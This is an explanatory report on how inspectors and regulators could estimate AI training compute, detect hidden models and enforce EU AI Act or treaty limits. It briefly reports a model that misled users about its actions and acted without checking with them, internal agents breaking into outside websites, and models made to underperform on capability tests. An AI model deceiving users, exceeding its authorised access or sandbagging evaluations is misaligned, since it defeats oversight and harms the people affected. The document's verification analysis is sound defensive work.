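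A model's knowledge of recent events helps date its training. If it can describe an election in March 2026 without a search tool or hidden notes, some of its training must have taken place after that election. This could matter under a treaty that bans training after a certain date. But the late training may have been a short fine-tuning run on a much older parent model. And if the model doesn't know about the election, its developer may have left recent text out of the training data.

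The tests in this section don't show which chips the developer used, where they were or who ordered the training run. A model trained in a secret data centre can give the same results on every test as one trained in a declared data centre. If a model descends from Llama 3.1 405B, anyone who downloaded Meta's weights could have fine-tuned it. To connect the model to a particular company, an inspector would need evidence such as chip logs, cloud invoices, saved training files or testimony from staff.

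## Models that are never released

All the methods so far require access to the model. If a developer trains a model and never releases it, outsiders have no scores to compare with a curve and no weights to download. The benchmark checks that Erben and colleagues suggest for undeclared runs have the same limit, because an inspector must first obtain the resulting model.

This gap matters more for some rules than for others. Erben and colleagues are concerned with undeclared runs by companies that deploy models in the EU without notifying the Commission, and an inspector can usually get access to a deployed model. But MIRI's proposed treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, even if the developer then deleted the model.

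### Internal models

In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly published results from models that nobody outside the company could use. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts in February at ten research-level mathematics problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results and mentions another unreleased model that disproved a geometry conjecture in May. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) notes, in a post of the same name, that the ten results came from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later, so that model was only temporarily unavailable.

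The largest case began on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 26 October it announced three more results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding one of these, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical basis of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it.

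OpenAI did not name the model that wrote its 722 math papers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, is a version of that model.

### Models for selected customers

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations and used the model to find weaknesses in cryptography. On 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. An inspector could test such a model only with the help of the developer or one of its customers.

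Sometimes a public model can stand in for the restricted one. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, which only verified organizations can use, has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. If so, an estimate of Fable's training compute should be about right for Mythos too, as long as the inspector avoids tests on which the safeguards lower Fable's score.

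### Bases and teachers

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October 2026. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI cancelled the release in September because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* explains that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with tasks without checking with them. OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models from Astra's base model, the version from before the later training.

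Tests of a later model can reveal the compute that went into a withheld base. If OpenAI releases a model built on the GPT-6.1 Astra base, an inspector who tests it will also measure the effects of that base's pretraining. The OpenAI release list shows GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, but a shared version number doesn't prove that they share a base with the withheld model.

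A model that serves only as a teacher is harder to find, because none of its weights end up in the student. In the earlier distillation example, an inspector who didn't know about the teacher would have estimated 10^25 FLOP from the student's scores and seen no sign of a secret run ten times that size.

A company can have a hidden model without a hidden pretraining run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) consider models that companies sell directly to customers without a public release. They think these models are probably either no larger than the public ones or made with a little extra training on the same base models.

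### Experiments and failed runs

Most of the compute that companies use for research and development (R&D) never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Nobody has published a breakdown of these uses.

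Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and got a total of $5 billion. Assuming one year would give a total of $4 billion and a 12% share for final runs, while assuming three would give $6 billion and 8%.

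The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives about $130 million using all the low values and $1.2 billion using all the high ones. Even $1.2 billion is only 24% of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that final runs were a minority of spending doesn't depend on the exact figures. Denain and Wu caution that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

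The remaining $4.5 billion could still have paid for a lot of hidden training. At $2 per H100-hour it buys 2.25 billion chip-hours. If the chips reached 20% of their peak speed, the hardware formula gives

2.25 × 10^9 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

One percent of that budget would have paid for a run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run at the treaty's approval limit of 10^22 FLOP would have cost about $28,000, so the budget could have covered about 160,000 of them. An inspector who perfectly estimated the compute of every model OpenAI released that year would still have learned nothing about these runs.

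Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, although the $50 billion also includes the cost of serving users.

### Signs of a hidden model

A developer's published results can show that it has a stronger model than any it has released, but only if outsiders can check them. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. A team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, but Hansen still thinks it contains a real solution. The withheld 1,147-page proof is much weaker evidence, because for now outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

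Estimating training compute from such results is much harder, partly because a company can use huge amounts of compute to run the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents (copies of a model working on a task) on Navier–Stokes and that they took 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent. The October manuscripts are better evidence of the model's own ability. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

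The manuscripts are also a selection. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family of results answers one problem, it published results for about 9% of them. Converting that share into FLOP would require a curve relating compute to performance on these problems. The curve would be difficult to fit now because new models may have seen the published solutions in training.

Human work may have contributed too. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it launched the effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for almost a year on related problems with a colleague who works for Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data.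 He says OpenAI did not answer when he asked again whether the model had trained on those sessions. Even if it hadn't, news that a problem is solvable can help a company decide where to use its compute.

OpenAI said in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This hints at the length of the training run, which is only one factor in its compute. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days, and 100,000 would perform about 10^26. Neither figure includes any earlier training that the model started from.

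That earlier training can be most of the total. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, and said it had no plans to release the model in the coming months. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company had simply continued training its general-purpose base models. The model also ran for hours at a time on problems. An outsider would have been wrong to infer a giant new pretraining run from the result.

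Cyber operations can reveal a model that its developer would rather keep hidden. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Digital Trends reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar methods on their websites. Traces like these can show how many agents took part and what they could do. But many copies of a known model might leave the same traces as a few copies of a better one, so the traces are poor evidence of training compute.

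How strongly an attack suggests a secret model also depends on which models people can already use. GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were previously unknown. Before that model existed, a sudden wave of such exploits would have suggested that someone had a secret model. Now a customer with access to GPT-6 Cyber could also be responsible.

A sudden gain in a released model is even weaker evidence of an unreleased one. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. Distillation from an unreleased model could produce such a gain, but so could better training data or distillation from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released.

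At best, evidence of a hidden model gives a minimum for its training compute. Suppose an inspector judges that a hidden model performs like one trained with a known recipe and 10^27 FLOP, and that no developer could be more than 20 times as efficient as that recipe. The hidden model then took at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If extra thinking improves its performance as much as 10 times the training compute would, the minimum drops to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The inspector would have to guess both the factor of 20 and the factor of 10.

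### How much silence proves

An inspector will often see no sign at all. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a secret run was to produce a model that inspectors would test. Let p be the probability of a secret run before any testing, and q the chance that such a run would lead to a model that inspectors test and recognize as undeclared. If they find nothing, and their tests never raise false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

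probability of a secret run = p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

Suppose p is 10% and q is 20%. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 would have a secret run and 20 of those would be caught. Of the 980 not caught, 80 would still have a secret run. That is about 8%, down from 10%, so the inspector has learned very little. If q were 90%, only 10 of the 910 not caught would have one, or about 1%.

| Chance that inspectors would catch a secret run (q) | Probability of a secret run after they find nothing |
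|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Inspectors may test a model without recognizing that it came from an undeclared run. If they tested the models from 90% of secret runs but recognized only half of those, q would be 45%, and finding nothing would lower the probability to 5.8% instead of 1.1%. A developer can also make a released model look weaker than it is, which would reduce q further.

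Waiting longer helps only if hidden models are eventually released. If 80% of secret runs never lead to a model that inspectors can test, the probability stays at 8.2% or above however many years pass. A company that needs income from its models has a reason to release something. A government laboratory or a company that uses its models only for its own research may have no such reason, and for such a developer q could be close to zero.

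## What an inspector could do with such estimates

An inspector who can test a declared model can estimate its training compute from those tests and compare the result with the developer's figure. How to interpret a mismatch depends on how far off the estimate could be. Epoch AI's confidence grades provide a scale for that error, with 90% ranges of about 3× in either direction for the top grade, 10× for the middle grade and 31× for the bottom grade.

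An estimate earns the top grade if the developer has reported every input, or if the only guess is the chips' utilization. Epoch AI's example of a less certain estimate is the one for MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported training it for a week on one V100 chip but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. Estimates that rely almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs get the lowest grade. An estimate from test scores alone would usually get the lowest grade too, or the middle grade at best, because the inspector has to guess how efficient the developer was.

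### A declaration that doesn't match the estimate

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold of 10^25. An inspector tests the model and estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the declared figure and twice the threshold.

To calculate the chance that the model is above the threshold, we can assume that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. We also need a starting assumption about the true figure, such as a flat prior on its logarithm. This means that, before the test and ignoring the declaration, the inspector considers a figure between 10^24 and 10^25 as likely as one between 10^25 and 10^26.

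The threshold is a factor of 2 below the estimate, or 0.301 on the logarithmic scale. At the top grade, the 90% range extends about 0.5 in each direction. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, one standard deviation is 0.5/1.645, or 0.304. The chance of a breach is then

Φ(0.301/0.304) = Φ(0.99) ≈ 84%

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. The table gives the results for all three grades. Its last column shows how often an honest developer would get an estimate at least four times too high.

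| 90% range in each direction | Range around the estimate (FLOP) | Chance of a breach | Chance of an estimate this high if the declaration is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3× | 6.3 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 84% | 2% |
| 10× | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 69% | 16% |
| About 31× | 6.3 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^26 | 63% | 25% |

The chance of a breach falls as the estimate gets less precise, but it stays above 50% because the estimate is above the threshold. The 63% at the lowest grade comes mostly from the flat prior.

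The inspector's conclusion changes a lot once it takes the declaration into account. Suppose that 5% of developers in this position lie, and that the liars are hiding a run of exactly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the assumption least favourable to the developer. At the top grade, the inspector's test result is about seven times as likely if the developer lied as if it told the truth, which raises the chance of a lie from 5% to 27%. At the other two grades, the chance rises only to 8% and 6%. An inspector who had reason to distrust the developer could start from a figure higher than 5%, but that reason would have to come from something other than the test scores.

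Any of these results could justify asking for records. An honest developer can easily answer such a request, and the Commission can drop the matter if the answers make sense. A finding of violation needs stronger evidence because it can lead to a heavy fine, and even a finding based on an 84% chance of a breach would be wrong about one time in six. Erben and colleagues recommend using test scores in this limited way, with the regulator investigating further if a model does unusually well for its reported compute.

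The bell curve also assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which may not be true. If an honest developer uses compute four times as efficiently as the developers of the models on the inspector's curve, its run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP produces an estimate of 2 × 10^25. Training on a stronger model's answers could have the same effect. Correcting for a fourfold advantage cuts the chance of a breach to 16%, 31% or 37%, depending on the grade. But the inspector can't tell from the scores whether to correct for this, because a developer that is unusually efficient, one that trained on a stronger model's answers and one that lied about its compute could all have models with the same scores.

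An honest counting error is easier to rule out. Even if the developer had missed 30% of its compute, the margin the EU's guidelines allow, the run would have used only about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Checks that need someone's cooperation

The inspector can narrow the question much further with information from the developer, its cloud company or a power meter.

| Check | What it needs that a finished model doesn't supply | Precision with honest inputs |
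|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two direct counts | Chip-hours, utilization and training tokens, plus active parameters if the model is closed | The counts usually agree within a factor of 2 |
| Cloud company's records | The chips the customer rented and for how long | An upper limit on compute |
| Power measurement | Readings from the chips during training | 10.4% median error in a small test |

The hardware count would help in this case, because at 40% utilization 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3.5 million H100 chip-hours, while 2 × 10^25 takes about 14 million. The developer would also have to report how many tokens it used, and the inspector could check whether the two counts imply the same amount of compute. But Erben and colleagues' tenfold cutoff for suspicious gaps is too loose here, since a developer that reported its chip-hours truthfully but only a quarter of its tokens would create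 only a fourfold gap. The inspector would have to ask the developer to justify each input, as Erben and colleagues also suggest.

Cloud records are harder for the developer to falsify. Suppose they show that it rented H100s for 4 million chip-hours. To exceed 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have had to average 70% of their peak speed, well above the usual 30–50%, unless they used a number format with a higher peak. If the developer had no other chips, this would be good evidence that it stayed below 10^25 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could split a run across several cloud companies, and that some developers and cloud companies are closely linked or part of the same firm. The EU's legal power to demand cloud data is also unclear. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company to release the records as proof of compliance.

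An inspector could also check energy use, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. Epoch AI estimates power draw by multiplying a chip's own power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. With these included, a 700-watt H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The declared run would have used about 5 gigawatt-hours and the suspected one about 19. These figures assume full power throughout, but a fourfold difference should still be visible if the developer has separate readings for the run.

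Direct measurement could be more precise. In a small laboratory test in 2026, a researcher ran 88 simulated training jobs on two V100 chips and estimated each job's FLOP from power use, memory activity and traffic between the chips. Some of the jobs were used to calibrate the method and the rest to test it. The median error was 10.4% for the best version and 12.9% for a simpler one that used only power.

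The researcher also designed jobs to fool the method. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. That error would make a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP look like 10^25. To disguise 2 × 10^25 as 5 × 10^24, the developer would need an estimate 75% too low. However, the tests used two old chips running artificial jobs, which is weak evidence about a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. An inspector must also have the meters in place before training starts.

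### The EU's powers in 2026

For most of the AI Act's first two years, the European Commission depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not yet given access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it.

That changed on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now insist on access, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The office still prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues.

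The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and the second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about the amount of training compute.

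The same procedure would suit the worked case. The AI Office could raise the mismatch informally, then send a formal request under Article 91 of the Act, and evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers were insufficient. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request risks a fine for that alone, so even a weak estimate can force a developer to either tell the truth or commit a second offence.

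The Commission's capacity to do this is growing but limited. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A screening test that needs little staff time could therefore help a small office choose which declarations to check first, even if the test is often wrong.

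The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk without settling the argument over compute. Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". Article 51(1)(b) also allows classification based on capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models that meet the main test (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the expert panel. The European Commission's *Article 52* extends this power to models that nobody has notified it about. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months.

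This decision doesn't require a compute estimate, although one could support it. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), which reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, lists training compute alongside model size and training data. It allows officials to infer compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, so they don't need an exact count.

Designation by capability works best for models near the frontier, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It would cover a distilled model that matched them, regardless of how much compute its own training used. But a model with the scores of an ordinary 2 × 10^25 FLOP run could be well behind the leading models of 2026. The Commission might then be unable to designate it by capability and would have to determine its training compute. Designation by capability also wouldn't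 show that the developer had lied.

Erben and colleagues would raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They rely on Article 51(1)(b) to catch dangerous models trained with little compute.

### Could evidence from models replace chip monitoring?

An international treaty would face the same problem with less cooperation. MIRI's proposed treaty relies mainly on monitoring chips, which gets harder as efficiency gains reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous training.

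A violator could also spread the chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a run that uses 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal a secret site. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps consumer hardware.

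If that happened, inspectors could try testing the models instead. They could test any model they had access to, however many chips its developer had used and wherever they were. They would not have to enter data centres, some of which may hold military secrets, or monitor people's home computers. Tests also measure what a model can do, which indicates danger more directly than a count of chips does. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could judge roughly how capable widely deployed systems are fairly easily, by using them or by observing their effects on the economy. They suggest that researchers could develop methods like Ruan and colleagues' for this purpose.

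The objection is that the efficiency gains that weaken chip monitoring also make it harder to infer compute from capability. If dangerous models can be trained on few chips, a high score no longer implies a large training run. In the earlier two-year example, the inspector couldn't tell from the model alone whether an apparent 10^25 FLOP run was banned or too small to need approval, because that depended on how fast efficiency had improved.

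Refitting the curve would help. Inspectors would have reliable compute figures for the runs that MIRI's treaty allows with approval, because they would be monitoring those runs. But the figures would only show how efficiently lawful developers train models, and a violator's efficiency could differ.

A violator may also keep its model secret, so failing to find one proves little. Scher and Thiergart name AI development and cyber operations as valuable uses of advanced AI that outsiders may struggle to detect. They suggest looking for secret projects through spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They would rely on the same methods if frontier AI no longer needed much compute, but they say it's unclear how well those would work. Inspectors could also track key researchers, though this would intrude on privacy and national sovereignty.

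Another study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), borrows a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks both whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Evidence from models can help check correctness by showing that a declared figure is implausible. It can help check completeness only when an undeclared model turns up, so it can't replace chip monitoring, which can reveal activity before there is a model to test.

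Chip monitoring would also remain useful for enforcing some rules after efficiency improved. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer with far more chips can usually apply the same improvements on a larger scale and stay ahead. Monitoring the largest clusters may be enough for a treaty meant to restrain whoever has the most capable models at the time, but a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger would require inspectors to monitor smaller and smaller clusters each year.

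### Limiting capabilities directly

A treaty could instead ban models that can do certain things, such as help someone build a biological weapon, however much compute they took to train. An inspector would not need to convert test scores into FLOP. Efficient training, distillation and extra thinking would no longer cause errors, because the rule would cover any abilities they gave the model.

The main drawback of testing a model's abilities is that it can't be done until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training. By the time an inspector finds a forbidden ability, someone may have copied or stolen the weights. Heim and Koessler consider capability a better guide to risk than compute, but too hard to measure early enough to serve as the first filter.

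A capability limit would also give developers a reason to train a model to do badly on the relevant tests, or to submit a weaker version than the one they use. Inspectors could check for a substituted model by having secure hardware calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights and code during the test and again in use. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory, but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. They are less hopeful about proving that a model has shown its full ability. They think methods for this might take one to five years to develop, and that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

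A model that is within the legal limit when tested can exceed it later if its developer trains it further. An inspector would therefore need to set the limit well below the dangerous level and test the model again after significant changes. A limit that low would prohibit some harmless models.

Deciding what to prohibit is difficult because the skill that lets a model attack software also helps companies find and repair flaws in their own software. Most benchmarks also cover narrow subjects. Erben and colleagues suggest combining a varied set of benchmarks into one score, which would be harder to manipulate. But a model with an average overall score could still be dangerous in one subject, so a treaty would also need separate limits for the most dangerous skills.

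Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first filter and let capability tests determine which precautions the developer has to take. Regulators could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided they could lift any that the tests showed to be unnecessary. This still requires a trustworthy compute figure before the model is finished, which only the developer's records or monitoring of its chips can provide.
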